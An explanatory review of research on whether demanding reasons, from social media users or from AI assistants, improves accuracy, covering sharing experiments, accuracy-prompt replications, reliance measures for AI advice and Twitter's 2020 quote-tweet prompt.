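# Whether making AI systems justify their claims improves the accuracy of people who read them

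## The question and how accuracy is measured

People encounter false claims in social media posts and in the answers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In both cases, researchers have tried asking for reasons. Psychologists have asked social media users to say why they think a headline is true before sharing it, hoping that they will share fewer false ones. Computer scientists have built systems that attach an explanation to each answer, hoping that readers can then tell good answers from bad ones. Whether AI assistants should have to give such reasons depends a good deal on whether the reasons make readers more accurate or just easier to convince.

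Evidence about social media users may not apply to AI assistants, because it concerns reasoning done by the users rather than by an AI system.

### Who does the reasoning

Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, tested about the simplest form of a demand for justification on social media users. Participants saw a headline and rated how likely they would be to share it. About half of them first had to respond to the request "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false." Fazio suggested several ways that explaining might help the person deciding whether to share. People who try to explain something often discover that they know less about it than they thought. Trying to explain also makes them draw on what they do know, slows them down, and may remind them to care about accuracy.

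Fazio's request is an example of friction, which is any added step or delay before a user can share content or accept an answer. An accuracy prompt is a similar but milder intervention, a message or question that makes people think about whether content is true without telling them which content is true. In the version Pennycook and Rand tested most often in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022), people rated the accuracy of one neutral headline before they saw any of the headlines they might share.

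When an AI assistant must justify its claims, the assistant writes the explanation and the person reads it. The reader doesn't have to search their memory or notice gaps in their own knowledge, and a fluent explanation could easily hide those gaps. If Fazio's suggestions about why explaining works are right, then its success with people who share headlines gives little reason to expect success with people who read AI answers.

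Still, reasons can be useful to people who did not write them. Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* that giving a reason might make the poster think again, and that the poster's friends could use the reason to judge the post. When an AI writes the explanation, only the benefit to readers remains, but that benefit could be large. Psychologists have found that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, and are better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when someone else made them. Readers may be just as strict with an AI's arguments, but this would be a different mechanism from Fazio's and needs its own evidence.

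Some designers try to make readers think for themselves before or while they see the AI's answer, for instance by withholding it until readers have given their own. This approach is usually called cognitive forcing.

### Justifications and process explanations

The word "explanation" can mean either a justification or a process explanation. A justification gives reasons and evidence for a claim, which a reader could in principle test. A process explanation describes how a system or person arrived at an answer, and it is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually produced that answer. Miller (2017) makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where a justification "explains why a decision is good" but need not describe how anyone reached it. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. The car's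 justification might be that stopping was lawful and safe, which does not describe how its software turned camera images into braking.

The same distinction applies to the reasons people give. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the false accounts that people sincerely give of their own choices, describes the case of Swati, who has picked out a pair of stockings. When asked "why these?", she takes the question as a request for a justification and answers that they are the brightest. They aren't, and she never tried to work out what had caused her choice.

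For a reader who wants to know whether an answer is true, a justification usually matters more than an explanation of the model's process. If an assistant gives the date of a treaty and points to the treaty's text, the reader can settle the question by checking the text, whatever happened inside the model. A process explanation could be faithful even though the answer was wrong. But a justification can be designed to win agreement and offer very little to test. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, gives the example of a system that justifies its advice by saying that the country's best physicians contributed to it. That might persuade a patient, but it wouldn't help the patient notice when the advice is bad.

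### Belief, sharing and decisions

Experiments use "accuracy" to refer to at least three outcomes. Some measure what people believe, usually by having them rate how accurate a headline is. Others measure what people say they would share, or what they do share. Most experiments on AI advice measure decisions by having participants choose an answer with the AI's suggestion in view, then marking that answer right or wrong.

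People's willingness to share a headline can differ greatly from their belief in it. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis with 194,438 participants from 40 countries, found that people rate true news as far more accurate than false news. The gap was a little over one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. Yet in the 20 experiments that Pennycook and Rand pooled, participants who had not been prompted to think about accuracy were nearly as willing to share false headlines as true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness was 0.34 for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. In experiments that *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reviews, whether a headline fit people's party politics predicted sharing much better than whether it was true.

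A method can improve what people share without teaching them anything about what is true, because it may only get them to use knowledge they already had. People often ask an AI assistant a question because they lack that knowledge.

### Two measures of what people share

In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend testing methods for countering misinformation on a mix of true and false items and scoring the two together. They point out that a method can reduce the number of false items people share by making them distrust everything. Because true news is far more common than false news, most of that distrust would fall on true news.

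The usual score is sharing discernment, the rate at which people share true items minus the rate at which they share false ones. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues prefer the discernment ratio, the rate of sharing false items divided by the rate of sharing true ones, so lower is better. In their example, a user shares 20% of the true posts they see and 10% of the false ones, and some method then cuts those rates to 15% and 5%. Sharing discernment stays at 10 percentage points. But if the user's feed is half true and half false, the false part of what they share falls from a third to a quarter. The discernment ratio also falls, from 1/2 to 1/3.

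In general, if people share a fraction *f* of false posts and a fraction *t* of true ones, and their feed holds *r* false posts for each true one, then what they pass on holds *r* × *f*/*t* false posts for each true one. The effect compounds when posts travel from user to user. After three rounds of sharing by people with a ratio of 1/2, the original proportion of false to true has shrunk to an eighth of what it was, and with a ratio of 1/3 it has shrunk to a twenty-seventh. (This assumes that everyone along the chain behaves alike, which real users won't.)

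The ratio also has a weakness, which is that it doesn't change when sharing of true and false posts falls by the same proportion. Suppose a method halves all sharing, from 20% of true posts and 10% of false ones to 10% and 5%. The ratio stays at 1/2 and the mix of shared posts is the same, though people share half as many true posts. But sharing discernment falls from 10 points to 5.

The number of true shares lost for each false share prevented depends on how much of the feed is false. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* reports an experiment in which 12.5%, 20% or 50% of the headlines were false. In a feed that is half false, the five-point cut in the earlier example removes one true share for every false one. In a feed that is 12.5% false, it removes seven true shares for every false one, and the false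 proportion of what people share falls from about 6.7% to 4.5%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false post does, which neither measure captures. Guay and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the effects on true and false items separately as well as the combined score.

### Reliance, and what average accuracy hides

When people make decisions with AI advice, reliance is how often they follow the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Overreliance is following the AI's answer when it is wrong. Error recovery is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person still answers correctly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports error recovery alongside the rate at which people agree with the AI's right answers. When a question has only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives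 the right one, so error recovery is 100% minus the rate of overreliance. With more options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one.

An invented example with two answer options shows why these distinctions matter. Without explanations, readers follow the AI's right answers 80% of the time and its wrong answers 50% of the time. With explanations, those rates rise to 90% and 70%. Readers are correct when they follow a right answer or reject a wrong one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, their accuracy without explanations is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50%, or 72.5%. With explanations, it is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30%, or 75%.

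| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right answers | 80% | 90% |
| Follows wrong answers (overreliance) | 50% | 70% |
| Error recovery | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time | 72.5% | 75% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right two thirds of the time | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right half of the time | 65% | 60% |

The explanations have the same effect on readers in every row, but they appear to help with the better AI and hurt with the worse one. They raise readers' accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lower it by 20 points when the AI is wrong, so the two effects cancel if the AI is right two thirds of the time. If the AI is right more often than that, explanations raise average accuracy even though readers have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often they follow right answers and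 how often they follow wrong ones shrinks from 30 points to 20. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the apparent benefit grows to 8.5 points.

Readers with explanations score 75%, the same as a reader who accepted everything from the 75% AI would, so their own judgment no longer adds to their accuracy.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove that in two-option decisions, if people cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and the AI beats chance, their expected accuracy rises linearly with how often they follow it. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, they can expect to get 50% correct if they follow it half the time and 70% correct if they always follow it. Anything that makes them follow the AI more often will therefore raise their expected accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge its answers.

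Schoeffer and colleagues also imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this AI. With the first, people follow the AI 30% of the time instead of 50%, and every answer they follow is correct. With the second, they follow it 90% of the time, and the only answers they reject are correct ones, which they reject mistakenly. The two would look equally good in an experiment that reported only average accuracy. Measuring only how often people follow the AI is no better, since people who follow this one 70% of the time could score anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which answers they follow.

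Researchers have not settled on a common way to report all this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and thirteen reported overreliance. Overreliance is hard to measure because someone who agrees with the AI may have held that view already. Twenty of the experiments therefore asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's, to see whether they changed their minds. However, Schoeffer and colleagues note that people outside the laboratory often form no separate judgment first, and that those who do may cling to it. Asking for a first answer is also a kind of cognitive forcing, so it could make participants more careful than ordinary readers.

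Average accuracy alone cannot show whether explanations help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. To show this, an experiment has to report results separately for right and wrong answers.

### Three views of AI explanations

Researchers hold roughly three views of how AI explanations affect readers. The most hopeful is that right answers tend to come with good reasons and wrong answers with bad ones, so readers who see the reasons will follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. If so, explanations raise readers' accuracy however good or bad the AI is, and the case for requiring them is strong.

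On a darker view, explanations persuade people whether or not they are true, because language models write fluent reasons for wrong answers too and readers respond to the fluency. The invented example above fits this pattern. So does *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), which found that written explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, both when the predictions were right and when they were wrong. On this view, a duty to explain could still raise average accuracy if the AI is good enough, but it would do this by making people follow the AI more often, and they would catch fewer of its mistakes.

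Others hold that explanations help only when readers can check them. Readers can check a step in a logic problem from the text itself, but not a claim about which features of an image mattered. Cohen and colleagues found that a language model's explanations helped people with verbal logic questions but gave no benefit beyond the answer alone on visual puzzles. This fits the view but doesn't prove it, because the two tasks also differed in other ways.

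On all three views, explanations can lead people to accept more right answers. The views differ on what readers do when the AI is wrong.

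## The view that giving reasons before sharing reduces false news

Most people say it is important to share only accurate news, but they also share headlines they could have recognized as false. One explanation is that they aren't thinking about accuracy at that moment. If so, asking them a question just before they share could stop a good deal of false news. Pennycook and Rand point out that this approach has the practical advantage of working before a false story spreads, whereas a correction comes afterwards. They also note that no company or government has to decide what is true, because users apply what they already know.

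Asking people how they know a claim is true demands more of them than asking whether it is accurate, because they have to come up with a reason instead of just clicking an answer. Most of the experiments on this idea are surveys in which people say what they would share, and some of the effects are large.

### Asking people how they know

Fazio recruited 501 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The study used 24 political headlines that looked like Facebook posts. Twelve were true and twelve were false, and equal numbers suited Republicans and Democrats. Participants first saw half of the headlines and rated how interested they were in reading each story. They then saw all 24, one at a time, and rated how likely they would be to share each, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 6 ("extremely likely"). Before each sharing rating, 241 of the participants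 had to explain how they knew that the headline was true or false.

People who didn't have to explain anything were almost as willing to share false headlines as true ones, with average ratings of 2.11 and 2.17. Those who explained gave false headlines a lower average rating, 1.79, but rated true ones about the same, at 2.20. The proportion who said they would be likely to share at least one false headline was 39% among those who explained, compared with 57% among those who didn't. This is close to an ideal result, since people became less willing to share false news and no less willing to share true news.

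If the six-point scale is converted to run from 0 (no willingness to share) to 1 (complete willingness), average willingness to share false headlines fell from 0.22 to 0.16, or by 29%. Fazio calls the fall, 0.32 points on the original scale, relatively small, but the ratings were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall.

The question had roughly half as much effect on false headlines that people had already seen once, in the first part of the experiment. It lowered the average for new false headlines from 2.16 to 1.74, and for repeated ones from 2.07 to 1.85. Fazio suggests that repetition makes a headline seem truer, so people find less wrong with it when they try to explain. This matters for social media, where people may see a popular false story many times.

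There are other reasons to expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory. The instructions told participants in both groups that some of the headlines were false, and real feeds carry no such warning. The false headlines also came from disreputable websites, and Fazio warns that results may differ when it is less obvious which stories are suspect. Headlines that survey participants are more willing to share do tend to get more shares on Twitter, but that doesn't show that a question which lowers people's ratings by 29% would lower their actual sharing by as much.

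### Separating the judgment from the reason

Fazio's question makes people decide whether a headline is true and say how they know. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested these two steps separately, with 1,668 participants who each saw up to ten news claims on subjects including politics, the coronavirus and whether dogs get jealous. One group only said whether they would share each claim. A second group first judged whether the claim was accurate. A third also wrote a reason for that judgment. A fourth did all of this and then worked through a checklist of common reasons for believing or disbelieving news, which the researchers had developed in an earlier experiment.

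Judging accuracy lowered sharing of true headlines by 18% and of false ones by 37%. Writing a reason lowered what was left by a further 14% and 27%. To get the combined effect, the remaining fractions have to be multiplied:

- True headlines: 0.82 × 0.86 = 0.71, or about 30% less sharing.
- False headlines: 0.63 × 0.73 = 0.46, or 54% less sharing.

The discernment ratio therefore fell by about a third. Judging accuracy without writing reasons would have lowered it by 23%, so more than half of the improvement came from the judgment alone.

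The checklist lowered sharing by another 18% for true headlines and 17% for false ones, so the ratio of true to false news shared stayed about the same. With the checklist added, people shared 42% less true news than those who had answered no questions, so more reasoning evidently isn't always better. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues still see a use for the checklist, because a platform could add up the ticks and show a poster's friends how many people doubted a story and why.

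The percentages make these methods look more selective than the statistical tests do. The researchers tested whether each step lowered sharing of false headlines by more points than sharing of true ones, and the difference was not statistically significant for any step. The difference for judging accuracy was fairly close to significant, with a p-value of 0.07. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if there is really none. For writing a reason, the p-value was 0.80, so there was no sign that it lowered sharing of false headlines by more points than sharing of true ones. The percentage fall was larger for false headlines because people shared fewer of them to begin with. For the checklist, the p-value was 0.06, but sharing of true headlines fell by more points than sharing of false ones.

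So writing reasons may only have made people more reluctant to share anything. That could still improve the mix of posts people share, but it is a weaker claim than Fazio's, because people would share less true news as well as less false news.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a likely explanation in whether people believed the headlines. Writing a reason made little difference to headlines that people had judged false, which they rarely shared anyway (6% of the time without a written reason and 5% with one). It lowered sharing of the headlines they had judged true. Some of those were in fact false, so asking for a reason helped, but many were true. Writing reasons seems to have weakened people's confidence in their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were correct.

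It isn't clear why Fazio's participants kept sharing true headlines and these participants didn't. The claims may have been harder to judge. Only about a quarter of the people who judged the true claim that Earth has more trees than the Milky Way has stars believed it, while 62% believed a false claim about toxic rain after wildfires. When people can't tell which claims are true, asking them for reasons can't selectively reduce their sharing of false ones. The researchers also removed participants whose written answers were obvious spam, reasoning that they hadn't really taken part, but a social media company would still have users who type nonsense to get past the text box.

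### Reminders that ask for no reasons

Accuracy prompts are the natural comparison because they remind people to think about accuracy without asking them to explain anything. If these reminders worked as well as written reasons, there would be little point in requiring the reasons.

Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group had completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. They included the unpublished ones, so selective publication did not inflate the average. Prompts lowered people's willingness to share false headlines by 10% and had no significant effect on true ones. Sharing discernment, the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines, rose by 72%, but from a low base. It grew from about 0.05 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

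Several kinds of prompt made participants less willing to share false headlines. Rating a single neutral headline lowered willingness by 8%. Other participants answered a question about how important accuracy was to them, watched a 30-second video or read tips on spotting false news. Willingness fell by 16.5% when participants rated ten headlines, or rated one and then got another kind of prompt. These results come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repeating the message helps.

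The next table compares these results with those for written reasons. The figures in the first row (Fazio's experiment) and the last row (the pooled prompts) come from average ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| What people did before saying what they would share | True headlines | False headlines | Discernment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained how they knew, for every headline | +3% (not significant) | −29% | −31% |
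| Judged accuracy, for every headline | −18% | −37% | −23% |
| Judged accuracy and wrote a reason, for every headline | −30% | −54% | −35% |
| Judged accuracy, wrote a reason and used the checklist | −42% | −62% | −34% |
| Received an accuracy prompt at the start | +2% (not significant) | −10% | −11% |

Written reasons appear to work much better than prompts, but a good part of that advantage could come from the timing and repetition of the question, and would remain if nobody had to write anything. Participants who wrote reasons thought about each headline just before rating it, while the prompts came only at the start. People who only judged the accuracy of every headline also did much better than people who got a prompt. The experiments used different headlines and different people, so small differences between the rows mean little.

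### How well the prompts replicate

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook et al., 2020) reports the best-known experiment on accuracy prompts. Participants rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline, then said how likely they were to share 30 headlines about COVID-19. The gap between their willingness to share true headlines and false ones was nearly three times as large as in a group that got no prompt.

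Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated this experiment as part of a large program that checks published findings in the social sciences. The first 701 participants showed no effect. The researchers then ran a second round, as the program's rules required, and the pooled 1,583 participants showed a small effect. The gap was 1.4 times as large among prompted participants as among the others, compared with 2.8 times in the original experiment. The researchers didn't adjust for having tested the data twice, which makes a false positive more likely. An alternative analysis found only weak evidence that the effect was real.

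Still, willingness to share false headlines, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 7% in the replication, close to the later average of 8% that Pennycook and Rand reported for this type of prompt. The original experiment probably overstated the effect, but the replication gives no strong reason to think it is zero.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also noticed that the original result didn't match the researchers' preregistered prediction, which was that the prompt would make people less willing to share false headlines. The prompt instead made them more willing to share true ones, and the published article didn't mention the prediction. The replication did find the predicted fall in false sharing, as did three later experiments by the original team. The discrepancy doesn't show up in sharing discernment alone, because that score improves whether people share more true headlines or fewer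 false ones.

The replication led to a second dispute, over whether the prompt works on Republicans. It significantly improved discernment among Democrats but not Republicans, although the difference between the groups wasn't itself significant. In a 2022 letter to the journal, van der Linden's group wrote that prompts had "little to no effect" on Republicans. If that were right, the method would fail with a large part of the American public.

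The two camps then agreed to analyze the same data together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) covers 21 experiments with 27,828 people, which the researchers analyzed in 70 ways. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans in all 70 analyses, though in half of them the improvement was significantly smaller than among Democrats. Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*, reports that false sharing fell by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats, depending on the analysis. These results make it hard to maintain that prompts have "little to no effect" on Republicans, but Pennycook told Fleischman that the teams never agreed on whether the effect is really smaller for them.

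Another challenge concerns people who share news out of habit, who may spread much of the false news. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood argued in 2023 that thinking about accuracy doesn't deter them. Handley-Miner and Metskas checked one of the experiments behind this claim in Clearer Thinking's *Report #12* (2025). In it, 839 people judged the accuracy of 16 headlines either before or after saying which they would share. Those who judged accuracy first shared less and were more discerning. The experiment found no sign that this benefit varied with how habitually people shared, which the original paper wrongly took to mean that habitual sharers didn't benefit. Handley-Miner and Metskas also found a wrongly worded question and a statistical model that failed to converge on a reliable answer, though Ceylan, Anderson and Wood dispute how serious the problems are. The experiment can't settle how habitual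 sharers respond.

*Combating misinformation* tested nine prominent methods on 33,233 Americans in the same setting, with true, false and misleading headlines. A wide variety of the methods improved discernment, both in what people believed and in what they would share. Since these methods work in different ways, inattention does not seem to be the whole problem.

### What the question changes in people's minds

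Fazio offered several explanations for why explaining might work and left it to later research to distinguish between them. They make different predictions about which false headlines a demand for reasons could stop.

The best-supported explanation is that asking people for reasons draws their attention to accuracy. *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy* (Dizikes, 2023), an MIT News article, describes an experiment on 3,157 American users of Twitter or Facebook, who answered questions about the accuracy of headlines, about sharing them, or about both. People who first had to say whether they would share a headline were 35% worse at telling true from false. Thinking about sharing seems to distract people from thinking about truth, so a reminder would plausibly help.

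If prompts work through attention, they should have the most effect on headlines that people already find hard to believe. Roozenbeek and colleagues found this pattern across 30 headlines. The less accurate a headline seemed to a separate group of people, the more the prompt reduced willingness to share it (a correlation of 0.57). The original experiment had shown the same pattern.

This is good evidence for the attention explanation, but it also means a prompt can do little about a false headline that seems true. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), describes research in 16 countries that is consistent with this limit. Thinking about accuracy improved what people would share in some countries, but not in those where more people believed the misinformation.

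Alternatively, the question may just slow people down. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, found that deliberation reduces belief in false headlines but not in true ones. If slowing down is what helps, even a pause unrelated to accuracy should do some good. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) reports a test of pauses that asked for no reasons. People who had chosen to share a false post received a distraction, a request to take another perspective or an existing type of nudge. Afterwards, between 66% and 78% of them still wanted to share it.

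Roughly a quarter to a third of the sharers decided not to share after a pause. The true effect is probably smaller, because the researchers followed only people who had already chosen to share, and some of them would have changed their answer if asked again without a nudge.

The explanation specific to giving reasons is that people discover how little they know. The results of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues fit this, because writing reasons reduced sharing only of headlines that people had judged true. It is also hard to attribute the drop to laziness, because participants had to write a reason whether or not they would share the headline. On a real platform, people could avoid writing a reason by not sharing, and that alone might reduce sharing.

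The best-known evidence that people change their views when they discover their own ignorance comes from politics. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked people to explain step by step how a policy, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, would produce its effects. Afterwards people rated their own understanding lower and took less extreme positions. People who instead listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did not become more moderate. This difference makes the finding harder to apply to social media, because "how do you know that this is true?" sounds more like a request for reasons than for an explanation of how something works.

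The finding about moderation has also failed to replicate. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the work in three experiments. Participants reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

Sharing a headline may be easier to give up than a political position, since little depends on it. But the failed replications remove the main outside support for the idea that giving reasons works by making people notice gaps in their knowledge. An experiment could test this more directly by asking some people to judge each headline, others to judge it after a pause as long as writing a reason takes, and others to write a reason first. If writing reasons did no better than pausing, it would not be worth users' effort.

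### People who share what they know to be false

All of these explanations assume that people share false news by mistake, but some share it knowingly. *Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines* re-analyzes, in its supplemental information, a survey of British social media users. The users said they would share false political claims 17.5% of the time even after identifying them as false.

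Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people why they would share headlines they had judged false. The most common answer, in 22% of cases, was that the story was entertaining or that it would be fun to see who fell for it. Another 17% thought it would start a good debate, and 11% wanted to warn others that it was false. Only about 1% said they would spread a claim they thought false because it helped their side. Asking such people whether a story is accurate doesn't tell them anything new, and some of them have harmless motives for sharing it.

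Giving moral reasons may work on people who recognize that a headline is fake. Effron, Qiu and Shulman (2026), in *Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines*, had people write about whether it would be ethical to share a story. This lowered their intention to share headlines that they recognized as fake and had no effect on true ones. Participants had to consider whether they could defend sharing the story, but they didn't need to learn more about the facts or think harder about them.

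### When justifying oneself backfires

Having to defend oneself can also make thinking worse. Psychologists have studied this for decades as accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's beliefs or actions to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that the benefits depend heavily on the circumstances. People think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, and if they believe it is well informed and cares about accuracy and how they reached their view.

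If people know what their audience thinks, they tend to adopt the same opinion to save themselves effort. If they have already committed themselves, they may think just as hard as they otherwise would, but they look for arguments to defend what they have said or done.

The survey experiments come fairly close to the favorable conditions. Participants answer to researchers whose politics they don't know and who seem to care about accuracy, and in Fazio's experiment they had to explain before saying whether they would share. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues set a harder test by having participants record a judgment before giving reasons for it. If people mainly defended their judgments, those who called a headline true should have become at least as willing to share it. They became less willing, so defensiveness can't have been the main effect there. But the participants had no stake in the headlines,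 and their friends weren't watching.

Asking people to commit to a claim can help if it happens early enough. *I Think This News Is Accurate* reports experiments in which people had to endorse a headline's accuracy when deciding whether to share it, but did not have to give reasons. This lowered sharing of fake news and raised sharing of real news, a better result than Jahanbakhsh and colleagues got from written reasons.

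In *A Market-Based Approach to Combat Misinformation*, Nichols (2025) let users stake money on the truth of what they shared, which improved the quality of the news they shared in three large experiments. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) let other people mark users' posts as trustworthy, and users learned to share more accurate posts, even ones that were less interesting. Both interventions gave people an incentive to be accurate without asking them to write down their reasons.

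Social media is a poor setting for asking people to give reasons. Users often know what their followers think, and many followers share their politics. If the request appears after a user has pressed "share", the user has already made a decision, and Lerner and Tetlock would expect them to defend it. A user who wants to share a false story about a politician can easily write "because he always lies" and post it. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) describes limited success when Twitter pushed users to add a comment before sharing a post.

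## What happened when platforms added friction

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter began prompting users to add a comment when they retweeted a post to their followers. The retweet button now opened a comment box, and writing in it turned the retweet into a "quote tweet". Of all the platform trials, this comes closest to requiring a justification, although users could still leave the box empty.

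There was good reason to think people needed to slow down before sharing links. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts, found that about 75% of forwarded links came from people who hadn't clicked on them. Someone who hasn't opened an article can't easily explain how they know it is true.

A trial shows that sharing became more truthful, and not just less common, only if shares of false posts fell by a larger percentage than shares of true posts.

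### What people wrote when Twitter asked for a comment

According to Twitter (2020), retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%. Because quote tweets had been much rarer to begin with, the combined total still fell by 20%.

Those three percentages are consistent only if quote tweets made up about 6% of shares before the change. For every 1,000 shares before the change, then, about 940 were plain retweets and 60 were quote tweets. Afterwards, there were about 724 retweets and 76 quote tweets, which is a gain of about one quote tweet for every fourteen retweets lost. About nine in ten of the remaining shares still had no comment. These counts are approximate because Twitter rounded its figures.

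The new comments were also short. Twitter found that 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters, which is just enough room for "Everyone should see this". By the same arithmetic, only about 5 of the original 1,000 shares became new quote tweets with comments of 25 characters or more. A one-word comment can call a claim false but can't give evidence for that judgment. Twitter had hoped that people would add their own thoughts, but it concluded that the prompt didn't appear to add context and withdrew it in December 2020.

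Researchers paid survey participants to write their reasons, but Twitter's users had no such incentive. Most users either ignored the box or didn't share.

Twitter nevertheless credited the prompt with slowing misleading information "by virtue of an overall reduction in the amount of sharing". Any overall reduction in sharing would do that, even if users became no better at choosing what to share. Twitter gave no figure for the prompt's effect on the prevalence of misinformation, though it evidently had some way of measuring this. In the same weeks, it stopped recommending posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and found that this made no significant difference to the prevalence of misinformation.

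Even the 20% is uncertain, because Twitter compared sharing before and after the change, in the middle of an election. Twitter also showed users reminders 389 million times that results might be late and that voting by mail was safe. Input, a technology news site, reported that Twitter labeled more than 300,000 disputed posts, showed an alert before anyone could retweet a flagged one, and asked people to read an article before quoting a post that linked to it. Any of these measures could have reduced sharing, while excitement about the election presumably increased it.

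### Which news lost the most shares

In *Sharing News Left and Right*, outside researchers Ershov and Morales (2024) examined what kind of news people stopped sharing, using more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets from around the time of the change. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15% on average. Outlets that third parties rated as less factual did not lose a larger share of their retweets than the others, and if anything they lost less. If the prompt had made people think about truth, the less factual outlets should have lost more.

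An earlier version of the study, Ershov and Morales (2021), put this more strongly, reporting that sharing fell more for highly factual outlets. It also reported that when Facebook changed its feed algorithm before the same election, without asking users to reflect on anything, sharing there fell more for less factual outlets.

The drop in retweets depended much more on an outlet's politics than on its factual quality. Retweets fell by around 20% for left-wing outlets and by only 5% for right-wing ones, although Twitter had meant the prompt to be neutral. If each side had started with 100 retweets, the right's share of the total would have risen from 50% to 54%.

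This wasn't a randomized experiment, so right-wing outlets may simply have had better stories in the last weeks of the campaign. Ershov and Morales found that differences in bots, in the tone of the tweets and in outlets' hostility to technology companies didn't account for the gap. Among individual users, conservatives changed their behavior less than liberals did. Ershov and Morales also compared tweets by college football teams, which had nothing to do with politics. Teams from mainly Republican counties lost fewer retweets than teams from Democratic counties. Conservative users therefore seem to have been more inclined to ignore the prompt, whatever they were sharing.

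That suggests how a prompt to be thoughtful could fail to improve the mix of news people share, or even make it worse. The people who heed it may be the ones who were already sharing decent news. If they share less and everyone else shares as much as before, reliable outlets lose the most shares.

The study rates outlets rather than individual stories. Even an outlet with a poor record publishes many true articles, and users could have become more selective among its articles without changing the outlet's total. The study would miss that improvement, but a large improvement in truthfulness would be hard to reconcile with its results.

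Although the prompt asked people to read articles before sharing them, it also reduced traffic from Twitter to the outlets' websites, probably because fewer people came across the links. Liberal outlets again lost more.

### Why friction alone may not help

Laura Jahn and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Indiana University use a computer simulation to show why slowing people down does not necessarily improve what they share. Their paper, *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, models a network of users who follow one another. Each post has a quality score and an engagement score for how appealing it looks. The two scores are independent, so an appealing post is no more likely to be good than a dull one.

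At each step some of the users become active, and the simulation works as follows:

1. An active user has a 50% chance of writing a new post. Otherwise they try to share one from their feed.
2. A user who tries to share runs into friction with probability *f* and gives up.
3. If nothing stops them, they share a post from their feed, and the more engaging a post is, the more likely they are to pick it.
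4. Users who have met friction before may have learned from it, with probability *ℓ*. Those who have learned pick by quality instead of engagement.

In the simulation, when nobody learns (*ℓ* = 0), more friction reduces the number of posts but doesn't change their average quality. When every user learns, setting friction (*f*) to 0.1 raises average quality by more than a third. Raising *f* above 0.1 doesn't improve quality further, because the friction then keeps stopping people who have already learned to choose well.

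The first result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Friction in this model affects posts at random, so it can't favor the good ones. Real friction might do better if people share false posts more hastily than true ones. The second result also depends heavily on its assumptions, which are that seeing a prompt can teach people to recognize quality and that they then act on what they learn. The simulation is therefore best read as showing what friction has to do to work. Twitter's prompt seems to have behaved like the version without learning.

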